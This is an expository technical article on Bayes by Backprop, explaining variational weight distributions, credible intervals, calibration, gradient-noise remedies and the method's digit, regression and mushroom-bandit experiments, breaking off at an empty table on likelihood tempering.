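# Bayes by Backprop and the use of sampled credible intervals in high-stakes prediction

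## What a network with uncertain weights is, and what its intervals mean

Bayes by Backprop trains a neural network to have a probability distribution, instead of a single value, for each of its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method because ordinary networks often fit their training examples closely but new ones badly, and make overconfident decisions. After training, a user can draw many complete sets of weights from the distribution and run the network with each. The spread of the outputs gives a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share (usually 95%) of the probability for some quantity, such as a patient's risk of dying. The same draws also give intervals for an effect estimate, which is the change in the output when one input, such as a treatment,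 changes and the others stay fixed.

### One best set of weights

A neural network is a function that passes an input $x$, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory values, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Once the designer has chosen the arrangement of layers, the weights $w$ determine the function. For a yes-or-no outcome, the final layer produces a probability, so Blundell and colleagues write the network as a probability model, $P(y \mid x, w)$, which gives the probability of outcome $y$ for input $x$ under weights $w$.

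Ordinary training searches for the weight set that makes the outcomes in the training data most probable. The software starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, using backpropagation to compute how the error changes with each weight. Many practitioners add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Either way, training produces a single weight set and discards all the others, including those that fitted the data almost as well.

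The resulting network does convey some uncertainty. An output of 0.3 for death within five years means that of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 30 are expected to die in that time. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that a doctor might explain it to a patient this way. But the output doesn't show how firmly the data support 0.3 over 0.15 or 0.5, and a network trained on 50 patients can output the same number as one trained on 50,000.

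### A distribution over weights

The Bayesian alternative keeps every weight set and attaches a probability to each. It starts from a prior, $P(w)$, the probability distribution given to the weights before any data come in. The likelihood, $P(D \mid w)$, is the probability of the observed data $D$ under a particular weight set. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution of the weights once the data have had their say:

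$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)}$$

As a toy example, suppose only two weight sets are possible and that, for a certain kind of patient, set A outputs a risk of death of 0.2 and set B a risk of 0.4. The prior gives each set a probability of one half. Of ten such patients, four die. The probability of these outcomes is $0.2^4 \times 0.8^6 \approx 0.00042$ under A and $0.4^4 \times 0.6^6 \approx 0.00119$ under B, so the posterior puts 26% on A and 74% on B. Ordinary training would keep B and output 0.4. The Bayesian prediction averages the two outputs in proportion to their posterior probabilities, which gives about 0.35, and the posterior keeps 0.2 as a possible risk.

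Averaging of this kind can change a decision even if nobody looks at an interval. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. A fitted equation with its single best coefficients puts his risk at 0.051, but the average over the plausible versions of the model is 0.047, which is below his threshold.

In a real network the weights are continuous, so the denominator $P(D)$ is an integral over every possible weight set. The nested nonlinear functions leave no formula for this integral, and trying every combination is infeasible. Even a tiny network of 1,000 weights has $10^{1000}$ combinations if each weight is limited to ten values. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, a tutorial by Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), describes two ways around this problem. One is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample each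 region of the weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Researchers often use one of these methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as a reference. It approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough, but it is slow.

Variational inference, the approach behind Bayes by Backprop, replaces the sampling problem with a fitting problem. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions $q(w \mid \theta)$ and adjusts the settings $\theta$ until $q$ lies as close as possible to the posterior. The fitted distribution is the variational posterior. In Bayes by Backprop it is usually a mean-field Gaussian, in which every weight has its own normal distribution, independent of the others. "Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence:

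$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(w \mid D)\big] = \int q(w \mid \theta)\,\log\frac{q(w \mid \theta)}{P(w \mid D)}\,dw$$

The divergence of $q$ from the posterior is the average, over many draws of weights from $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio between $q$'s density and the posterior's density at each draw. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The posterior cannot be computed because $P(D)$ is intractable, but $P(D)$ only adds a constant that does not depend on $\theta$, so the fitting can ignore it. The fitting minimises the remaining terms, called the variational free energy, which are the divergence of $q$ from the prior plus the expected misfit to the data. Some authors flip the sign and maximise the result, which they call the evidence lower bound.

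Because $q$ is so simple, intervals from a variational posterior can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the prediction, though overly narrow ones are the usual worry. Suppose a model has two weights, and the data determine their sum fairly well but their difference poorly, so that the true posterior is a normal distribution in which each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and the two have a correlation of −0.9. The mean-field Gaussian with the smallest divergence gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.44. A prediction that depends on the difference of the weights then has a spread of 0.62 instead of 1.95, and one that depends on their sum has a spread of 0.62 instead of 0.45.

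### Credible, confidence and predictive intervals

Imagine a clinic that has followed ten patients with the same characteristics for five years, three of whom died, and a national registry with 10,000 such patients and 3,000 deaths. Both have seen a death rate of 30%. In the registry that figure is solid, and in the clinic it is little better than a guess. The table starts from a flat prior, under which every risk between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand. (With so few patients, that prior also pulls the clinic's average estimate up to 0.33.)

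| Data | 95% credible interval for the risk | 95% predictive interval for deaths among the next 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 deaths in 10 patients | 0.11 to 0.61 | 10 to 63 |
| 3,000 deaths in 10,000 patients | 0.29 to 0.31 | 21 to 39 |

Given the model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the risk lies in the credible interval, between 0.11 and 0.61, which is how most people expect to read an interval. The 95% in a frequentist confidence interval describes the method used to calculate it. If a great many clinics each followed ten patients and used the same method, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true risk. For three deaths in ten patients, one standard method gives 0.07 to 0.65. This range is close to the credible interval, but frequentist statistics assigns no probability to the true risk lying within it.

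A predictive interval is a range for a future observation, here a count of deaths, so it must account for chance in who dies as well as uncertainty about the risk. It is useless for a yes-or-no outcome in one patient, because the range would include both death and survival. It is useful for measured quantities such as temperature or blood pressure.

The table also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, or here, which value of the risk is right. More data can reduce it: 9,990 further patients shrink the credible interval from half the scale to a small fraction of it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, and it accounts for nearly all of the 21-to-39 spread that remains when the risk is known almost exactly. More patients of the same kind will not remove it, but a new blood test might, by splitting the group into people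 at higher and lower risk. The boundary between the two kinds therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. In the Bayesian neural networks that Jospin and colleagues describe, the distribution over weights represents epistemic uncertainty and the outcome model $P(y \mid x, w)$ represents aleatoric uncertainty.

Riley and colleagues made this comparison with real records of heart-attack patients. To predict death within 30 days, they built the same type of model twice, once from 40,830 patients and once from a random 500 of them. The small-sample model gave one patient an estimated risk of 0.24, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model on thousands of resampled copies of the data, so it is not a credible interval, but it serves the same purpose. That range is too wide to help a doctor much. Where there is a threshold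 for treatment, they suggest looking at how much of the distribution falls on each side. A split of 60% to 40% might be a reason to gather more information first. Passing a case to a human or a further test instead of acting on the prediction is called deferral.

### Whether the numbers are right

The simplest test of an interval is coverage, which is how often intervals of a stated level contain the true value. If an engineer computes 95% predictive intervals for 1,000 measurements and 800 of the measurements fall inside, coverage is 80% and the intervals are too narrow. Coverage is harder to check for a risk, because researchers can observe whether a patient died or survived but not the patient's true risk. They can check it directly in simulations, where they set the true risk themselves. With real patients, they have to compare groups instead.

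Most published checks concern the probabilities instead. Calibration, in the sense that matters for classification, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Its commonest measure is the expected calibration error, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines by sorting $N$ predictions into bins $B_i$ according to their confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

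Here $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence in a bin and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of its predictions that were correct. If 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 are correct, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 are correct, the error is half of 0.1 plus half of 0, or 0.05. For a risk model, we similarly compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event.

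Log loss, also called cross-entropy in machine learning, scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A predicted risk of death of 0.3 scores 1.20 if the patient dies and 0.36 if the patient lives. Valdenegro-Toro classes log loss as a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Expected calibration error lacks this property. On a ward where half the patients have a true risk of 0.1 and half a true risk of 0.5, a model that outputs 0.3 for everyone has an expected calibration error of zero, because 30% of the patients die. Its average log loss is 0.61, compared with 0.51 for a model that outputs each patient's true risk.

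Calibrated probabilities and correct interval coverage are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. If the lazy model gives every patient a credible interval of 0.29 to 0.31, its probabilities remain perfectly calibrated, but no interval contains its patient's true risk. If it instead outputs 0.5 with an interval of 0.05 to 0.95, every interval contains the true risk, but the probabilities are off by 0.2. A good log loss doesn't show that the intervals are correct either. Log loss and calibration both use only the final averaged probability, so two models with identical averages and very different intervals score the same. For numerical outcomes, many authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, use "calibration" for the agreement between interval levels and coverage, so the claim that a network is "well calibrated" can refer to either property.

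Riley and colleagues insist that developers aim for well-calibrated predictions whatever method they use for the intervals, since otherwise the intervals describe the uncertainty around wrong numbers. These measures also hold only for data like the test data. Under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, a model that passed every check at one hospital may fail them at the next.

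### Rivals and precursors

Nearly every comparison with Bayes by Backprop includes two other methods, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble is several ordinary networks, typically five, that share the same design and training data but start from different random weights. The user pools their predictions and treats disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. The user keeps dropout on after training, repeats each prediction many times and treats the varying answers as approximate samples from the posterior.

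Putting a distribution on weights is a much older idea than any of these. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs, and used the Bayesian evidence $P(D)$ to penalise models more complex than the data warranted. His analysis dealt with small changes in the weights after training. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, included the uncertainty in training itself, with one mean and one variance per weight. Their reasoning came from data compression. A weight that may be imprecise takes fewer bits to transmit, and the message length needed to send it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its fitted distribution and the prior. Their exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In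 2011 Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, used random samples to estimate what Hinton and van Camp had calculated exactly, which made the approach usable for most kinds of network. Blundell and colleagues built directly on Graves's method. They removed a bias from its gradients, which determine how the weights change at each training step, and allowed non-Gaussian priors.

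## The 2015 Bayes by Backprop algorithm and its first experiments

Bayes by Backprop stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight, so a network has about twice as many parameters as an ordinary network with the same architecture. Training adjusts both in gradient steps, much as ordinary training adjusts the weights. To do this, Blundell and colleagues needed a loss function that measures how far the learned weight distribution is from an intractable posterior, and a way to compute gradients of that loss when the weights are random.

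### Deriving the cost

The derivation starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the variational posterior and the true one. Bayes' rule replaces $P(w \mid D)$ with $P(D \mid w)P(w)/P(D)$, and the logarithm turns the products into sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(w \mid D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w \mid \theta) - \log P(w) - \log P(D \mid w)\big] + \log P(D)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over weight draws from $q$. The last term is the constant that training can ignore, which leaves the variational free energy:

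$$\mathcal{F}(D,\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(D \mid w)\big]$$

Blundell and colleagues call the first term the complexity cost and the second the likelihood cost. Because a divergence is never negative, $\mathcal{F}$ can't fall below $-\log P(D)$, and it equals that value only if $q$ matches the posterior exactly.

If the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the complexity cost of a single weight has a simple formula:

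$$\log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The $\mu^2$ term pulls the mean towards zero. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a form of weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. The logarithm grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so every weight keeps some uncertainty. The likelihood cost usually pushes $\sigma$ down, because random weights fit the data worse than well-chosen fixed ones. As a result, $\sigma$ stays close to $\sigma_p$ for weights that hardly affect the fit and becomes small for weights that the predictions depend on.

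### Gradients through a random draw

The likelihood cost is an average over all possible weight sets, which the software has to estimate from a few weight draws. But if the software draws a weight of 0.5 from a normal distribution, that number alone doesn't show how the draw would have changed if $\mu$ had been slightly larger.

The reparameterisation trick separates the randomness from the parameters. The software first draws a noise value $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and then computes the weight:

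$$w = \mu + \log(1 + \exp(\rho))\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\log(1+\exp(\rho))$ is $\sigma$. Training adjusts $\rho$, which can take any value, and the formula keeps $\sigma$ positive. For a given $\epsilon$, raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $w$ by 0.01, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 changes $w$ by $0.01\,\epsilon$.

Blundell and colleagues prove that gradients computed this way are unbiased, meaning that their average over many draws equals the true gradient. For any differentiable function $f$ of the weights and parameters,

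$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(w,\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\frac{\partial w}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

The proof rewrites the average over $w$ as an average over $\epsilon$. Since the distribution of $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, the derivative can move inside the average. Most of the computation goes into $\partial f/\partial w$, which ordinary backpropagation already provides, and the updates for $\mu$ and $\rho$ both use it.

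### One update by hand

This example uses a network with a single weight $w$ and output $wx$. The prior is $N(0,1)$, and there is one observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior is $N(1, 0.5)$, which has a mean halfway between the prior mean and the observation and a standard deviation of 0.71. Training starts at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and the first noise value is 0.5. The table follows the seven steps in the paper, with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1.

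| Step | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw $\epsilon$ from $N(0,1)$ | $0.5$ |
| 2 | $w = \mu + \log(1+\exp(\rho))\,\epsilon$ | $0 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ |
| 3 | Collect the parameters $\theta = (\mu, \rho)$ | $(0,\ 0.541)$ |
| 4 | $f = \log q(w \mid \theta) - \log P(w) - \log P(D \mid w)$ | $1.125$ plus a constant |
| 5 | $\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}$ | $-1.5 + 0.5 = -1.0$ |
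| 6 | $\Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1+\exp(-\rho)} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$ | $-0.95$ |
| 7 | $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\Delta_\mu,\quad \rho \leftarrow \rho - \alpha\Delta_\rho$ | $\mu = 0.1,\ \rho = 0.636$ |

The gradient for $\sigma$ itself is −1.5. Multiplying it by 0.632, the rate at which $\sigma$ changes with $\rho$, gives the −0.95 in step 6. The update moves $\mu$ from 0 to 0.1, towards the correct value of 1, but it increases $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.06, when $\sigma$ should shrink to 0.71.

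This isn't an error in the arithmetic. The drawn weight of 0.5 was too low for an observation of 2, and because $\epsilon$ was positive, a larger $\sigma$ would have put this particular draw closer to the data. A draw on the other side gives the opposite signal. With $\epsilon = -1$, the gradient for $\sigma$ is +3, which narrows the distribution sharply. For any $\epsilon$, the two gradients at this starting point are

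$$\Delta_\mu = 2\epsilon - 2, \qquad \Delta_\sigma = 2\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon - 1$$

Their averages are −2 and +1, so over many updates $\mu$ rises and $\sigma$ falls, and both settle at the exact posterior. The free energy falls from 3.42 to 2.27, which is $-\log P(D)$. But the gradient for $\sigma$ has a standard deviation of about 3.5 around its average of 1, and 56% of draws push $\sigma$ in the wrong direction. Averaging ten draws, the most that Blundell and colleagues tried in their digit experiments, would reduce the standard deviation to 1.1, which is still larger than the average. This noise matters for intervals because it disturbs the values of $\sigma$ most, and the width of the intervals comes from those values.

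### Reducing the noise

Training software processes examples in small groups called minibatches and averages their gradients, which would normally cancel much of the noise. But a separate weight draw for every example is expensive, so the standard implementation uses one draw per minibatch. All the examples then share the same $\epsilon$ and err in the same direction. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, express the problem as a formula. For $N$ training examples and minibatches of $B$, the estimate of the total log-likelihood has variance

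$$N^2\left(\frac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{Var}[L_i] + \frac{B-1}{B}\,\mathrm{Cov}[L_i, L_j]\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the log-likelihood of example $i$ under the drawn weights. A larger minibatch shrinks the first part. It does nothing for the second, which comes from the shared draw.

Their remedy, local reparameterisation, samples the sum that each unit computes instead of the individual weights. If the weights are independent and normal, the sum for a unit with inputs $a_i$ is also normal, with mean $\sum_i a_i\mu_i$ and variance $\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$. The software can draw a separate sum for each example. In a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs, that takes 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million.

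Kingma and colleagues measured the effect on a digit-recognition network with minibatches of 1,000. After ten epochs, or passes through the training data, the variance of the gradients in the top layer was 49,000 with a shared draw, 14,000 with separate draws and 7,800 with local reparameterisation. An epoch took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds for separate draws. (They gave no time for the shared draw, which is much cheaper than separate draws, so the 200-fold speedup is not over the standard implementation.)

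Local reparameterisation works exactly only for fully connected layers. Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, apply the same weights at many positions, which makes the sums depend on one another. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a way to treat these layers as well. The minibatch still shares one noise matrix $\widehat{\Delta W}$, but each example $n$ gets its own pattern of sign flips from two random vectors of +1s and −1s:

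$$\Delta W_n = \widehat{\Delta W} \circ r_n s_n^{\top}$$

Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so a flipped value is as likely as the original and the gradients remain unbiased. In the one-weight example, flipping $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to −0.5 gives gradients of −3.0 for $\mu$ and +0.5 for $\sigma$. Averaging the two draws gives −2.0 and −0.5, so the gradient for $\mu$ is exactly right. The gradient for $\sigma$ is closer to the correct value of +1 than before but still has the wrong sign, because both draws have the same magnitude.

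In larger networks the leftover error was negligible. Wen and colleagues found that with shared draws, the gradient variance stopped falling somewhere between minibatches of 100 and 1,000 examples, whereas with Flipout it kept falling up to the largest minibatches they tried, about 8,000. When they trained two networks by Bayes by Backprop with minibatches of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third as many iterations, but each took twice as long, so training was 1.5 times as fast. Both remedies leave the free energy unchanged. They help training reach the best mean-field Gaussian sooner but do not correct its errors in approximating the posterior.

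### The prior and its share of each minibatch

Blundell and colleagues got their best results with a prior that mixes two normal distributions, both centred on zero:

$$P(w) = \prod_j \Big[\pi\,N(w_j \mid 0, \sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\,N(w_j \mid 0, \sigma_2^2)\Big]$$

The wide component, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, allows a few large weights, while the narrow one, with standard deviation $\sigma_2$, keeps most weights very close to zero. The digit experiments tested values of $\sigma_1$ between 0.14 and 1 and of $\sigma_2$ between 0.0003 and 0.0025, with a quarter, half or three quarters of the prior in the wide component.

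The divergence between a normal distribution and such a mixture has no simple formula, so step 4 of the update evaluates $\log q(w \mid \theta) - \log P(w)$ at the drawn weights instead of using an exact complexity cost. This works with almost any prior, but it can add noise. In the one-weight example, the exact formula would reduce the standard deviation of the gradient for $\sigma$ from 3.5 to 2.4. Blundell and colleagues compared the two approaches where both were possible and found neither better in practice.

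Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's settings during training, but this made the results worse. A prior has only a few settings, so they adapt quickly and fit the arbitrary weights that the network starts with. The complexity cost then penalises the weights for moving away from those poor values. The researchers instead fixed the settings before training and chose among them by performance on validation data, which is held back from training.

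The complexity cost applies to the whole data set, so training has to divide it among the minibatches. If there are $M$ minibatches in an epoch and the $i$th carries a share $\pi_i$, its cost is

$$\mathcal{F}_i = \pi_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(D_i \mid w)\big], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i = 1$$

Graves had given each of the $M$ minibatches an equal share, $1/M$, of the complexity cost. Blundell and colleagues preferred $\pi_i = 2^{M-i}/(2^M - 1)$, which halves the share from each minibatch to the next. Their training set of 50,000 digits, split into minibatches of 128, gives 391 minibatches per epoch. The first carries half the complexity cost and the first ten carry 99.9% of it, so the other 381 updates depend almost entirely on the data. They argued that the prior should count for more at the start of learning, when the data have hardly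 changed the weights. That argument fits the first epoch better than later ones, because the schedule restarts every epoch. Under either scheme the shares must sum to one, and adding the full complexity cost to every minibatch would give the prior 391 times its proper weight.

### Digit recognition and pruning

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 of the training images and used the other 10,000 for validation. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each network misclassified.

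| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

At 1,200 units, the mixture prior and dropout differ by four errors on 10,000 images, far too few to show that either is better. The two priors differ by 72 errors, so the choice of prior determined whether Bayes by Backprop matched dropout or did worse than ordinary training. Bayes by Backprop also took about twice as long as dropout per iteration.

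Two groups of students at the University of Cambridge later rebuilt the experiments. Flamich, Matejovičová and Biggio (2019) got an error of 1.92% at 800 units, against 1.45% for dropout. Macijauskas, Sadiq and Bøe (2023) came closer to the original figures, with 1.37% at 800 units and 1.48% at 1,200 using the mixture prior. Their dropout networks had errors of 1.60% and 1.43% at those sizes. Both projects were small and had limited tuning, but they support the modest reading of the original result, that Bayes by Backprop can recognise digits about as well as dropout.

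Blundell and colleagues then used the fitted distributions to decide which weights the network could do without. They ranked the weights by signal-to-noise ratio, $|\mu|/\sigma$. A weight with a ratio of 0.1 is positive in 54% of draws and negative in 46%, so it contributes little except noise. They set the lowest-ranked weights to zero in a network of 2.4 million:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
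|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

The error before pruning is lower than in the first table because this network came from the end of training rather than the point of lowest validation error. Flamich and colleagues could remove 90% of their network's weights with no loss of accuracy. When they removed the 90% of a dropout network's weights that were smallest in absolute value, its error rose from 1.45% to 17.01%.

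Pruning shows that the ratio of $\mu$ to $\sigma$ carries information about which weights matter. It doesn't test the size of $\sigma$, because doubling every $\sigma$ would make the intervals much wider without changing the ranking. Blundell and colleagues also didn't report how pruning affected the spread of the predictions, to which the noisy weights may well have contributed.

### The regression curve

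The experiment closest to the subject of intervals is also the least quantitative. Blundell and colleagues generated noisy points from a wavy curve,

$$y = x + 0.3\sin\big(2\pi(x+\epsilon)\big) + 0.3\sin\big(4\pi(x+\epsilon)\big) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, 0.02)$$

where $\epsilon$ now stands for noise in the data. They trained an ordinary network and a Bayes by Backprop network on the points and plotted the results side by side. Beyond the range of the data, the ordinary network continued along a single curve with almost no uncertainty. The Bayesian network's predictions fanned out, as they should when many continuations fit the data equally well. Both student groups reproduced this contrast.

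The shaded bands in the plot are interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the predictions. Readers used to 95% intervals can easily misjudge them, since for a normal distribution a 95% interval is 2.9 times as wide. More importantly, the plot shows that the band widens where there are no data, but not that it has the right width anywhere. Blundell and colleagues generated the data, so they could have drawn thousands of new points and counted how many fell inside the band. They didn't report such a count, and no experiment in the paper measured coverage.

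### The mushroom bandit

The last experiment used sampled weights to make decisions. In a contextual bandit, an agent repeatedly sees a description of a situation, picks one of several actions and receives a reward. It does not find out what reward another action would have brought, just as a doctor sees only how a patient responds to the treatment given. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward may never discover that another action is better.

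Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, solves this by choosing actions at random, each with a probability equal to the agent's belief that it is the best one. At each step the agent draws one set of weights from the posterior, acts as though those weights were correct, and updates the posterior with the reward. Suppose skipping an unfamiliar mushroom is worth 0, and the predicted reward for eating it has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 4 across draws. An agent that relied on the mean would never eat it. An agent using Thompson sampling would eat it 31% of the time, and less often as experience narrows the spread.

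The printed algorithm mistakenly tells the agent to pick the action that "minimises" the expected reward, which would make it seek out poison. The general description of Thompson sampling, just before the algorithm, correctly uses the highest expected reward. *BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2016), which applied the method to a dialogue system, also wrote the rule as a maximum.

The mushrooms came from a public data set that lists their features and whether they are edible. The agent earned 5 points for eating an edible mushroom and nothing for skipping one. If it ate a poisonous mushroom, it lost 35 points half the time and earned 5 otherwise, an average of −15. For each choice, the agent drew the weights twice and averaged the two predictions. Averaging reduces the spread of the predictions, so the agent explores less. In the example above, the chance of eating the mushroom drops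 from 31% to 24%.

Blundell and colleagues scored agents by cumulative regret, the total reward lost compared with an oracle that knows which mushrooms are poisonous. The comparison agents used ordinary networks and acted at random 0%, 1% or 5% of the time. The agent that never acted at random ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps, while the agent that did so 5% of the time kept exploring too much. The Bayes by Backprop agent tried both eating and not eating from the beginning and soon made almost no mistakes. These results are averages over five runs.

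Blundell and colleagues conceded that variational methods are known to understate uncertainty, which could make an agent stop exploring too soon, but said they "did not find this in practice". This is only weak evidence that the method's intervals are wide enough. To succeed, the agent only needs predictions that vary enough at first to make it try both actions, and vary less later. An agent whose 95% intervals contained the truth 70% of the time might do just as well as one with accurate intervals.

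Bayes by Backprop did less well in a broader test. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, compared many methods on the mushroom task and seven other bandits built from real data, with 50 runs of each. The table shows each method's regret as a percentage of the regret of an agent acting at random. The first three rows are Bayes by Backprop with different settings, including the noise level and the width of the prior.

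| Agent | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings guessed in advance | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 |
| Settings tuned on the mushroom task | 10.9 | 25.3 | 60.9 |
| Settings tuned on the Statlog task | 4.1 | 1.9 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary network, always taking the best predicted action | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 |

With guessed settings, Bayes by Backprop did better than the ordinary network on the mushroom task but much worse on the other two. On Statlog, its regret varied more than tenfold depending on the settings. Across all the tasks, it ranked in the bottom half of the methods compared.

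To find the cause, Riquelme and colleagues applied Bayes by Backprop to a linear model, where they could compute both the exact posterior and the best mean-field approximation. More training between decisions improved the results, but they stayed worse than those of the exact mean-field solution. The amount of training mattered far more than the difference between the mean-field solution and the true posterior, so in this setting the slow, noisy fitting of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ did more damage than the assumption of independent weights. A risk model trained once on a fixed set of records can be trained for longer than a bandit agent, which has to retrain constantly and act before $\sigma$ settles.

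Lipton and colleagues had better results on a task in which exploration was essential. Their agent learned to book cinema tickets by conversing with a simulated customer, and it drew one set of weights for each choice. It succeeded in 49% to 50% of bookings, depending on how they computed its training targets, compared with 27% for the standard agent. Both kinds of agent first needed recorded conversations from a simple rule-based program. The experiments used 100, but the exact number mattered little, and even one successful conversation could be enough for an agent to start learning.

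### The starting sigma and the weight on the prior

Blundell and colleagues did not give a starting value for $\sigma$, but it turned out to be important. Macijauskas and colleagues listed "Weight initialization matters a lot" among the lessons of their replication. If a unit sums 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight with a $\sigma$ of 1, it receives noise with a standard deviation of 32, which hides any signal from the data. If $\sigma$ starts at 0.01, the standard deviation is only 0.32.

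Later advice mostly favours small starting values for $\sigma$. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) recommends a tenth or a hundredth of the typical size of the means for its variant of the method. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) starts $\sigma$ near zero and phases in the complexity cost, so that training at first resembles that of an ordinary network. This improved accuracy but slightly worsened calibration, which is a better trade for image recognition than for uses that need reliable intervals. Lipton and colleagues instead started $\sigma$ at the prior's value because they wanted their agent to act at random at first. *A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference* (2019) suggests that the best choice may depend on the data and says a good method is "still to be discovered".

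Good initialization can greatly improve accuracy. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) reports that a large image-recognition network with a mean-field Gaussian achieved results comparable to the best methods of its time when training began from a sensible point. Initialization improves the uncertainty estimates less. In an experiment in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), the network lost its uncertainty in the gap between two groups of data points even though training began from a solution already fitted to a reference posterior. This suggests that the free energy itself causes the problem, rather than the search for its minimum.

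Results are also sensitive to a multiplier on the complexity cost. The derivation fixes it at 1, but many users lower it. Macijauskas and colleagues could not get the regression experiment to work until they added their own weighting. Kingma and colleagues found that dividing the complexity cost by 3 seemed to prevent underfitting in a related method. *BALI* (2024) tried three multipliers for Bayes by Backprop on small synthetic data sets. The network underfitted with a large multiplier and was overconfident with a small one.

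Larger networks have a greater need for a multiplier because every extra weight adds to the complexity cost while the amount of data stays the same. According to *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), the variational posterior of a very wide network collapses to the prior unless something rebalances the complexity cost and the data term. Changing the starting point doesn't prevent this. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) reports that very small starting variances and pretrained means had "little impact on the overall results". In *Good Initializations*, the complexity cost completely dominated the training of another large image network until the prior's variances were also learned, which Blundell and colleagues had advised against.

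Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, asked whether any multiplier could restore both the predictions and their spread. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer of $H$ units, for which they could work out the answer exactly as $H$ grows. They considered multipliers of the form $\tau/H^c$, with $\tau$ and $c$ constant, and compared the results with the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network.

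| Multiplier | Average prediction | Spread of predictions |
|---|---|---|
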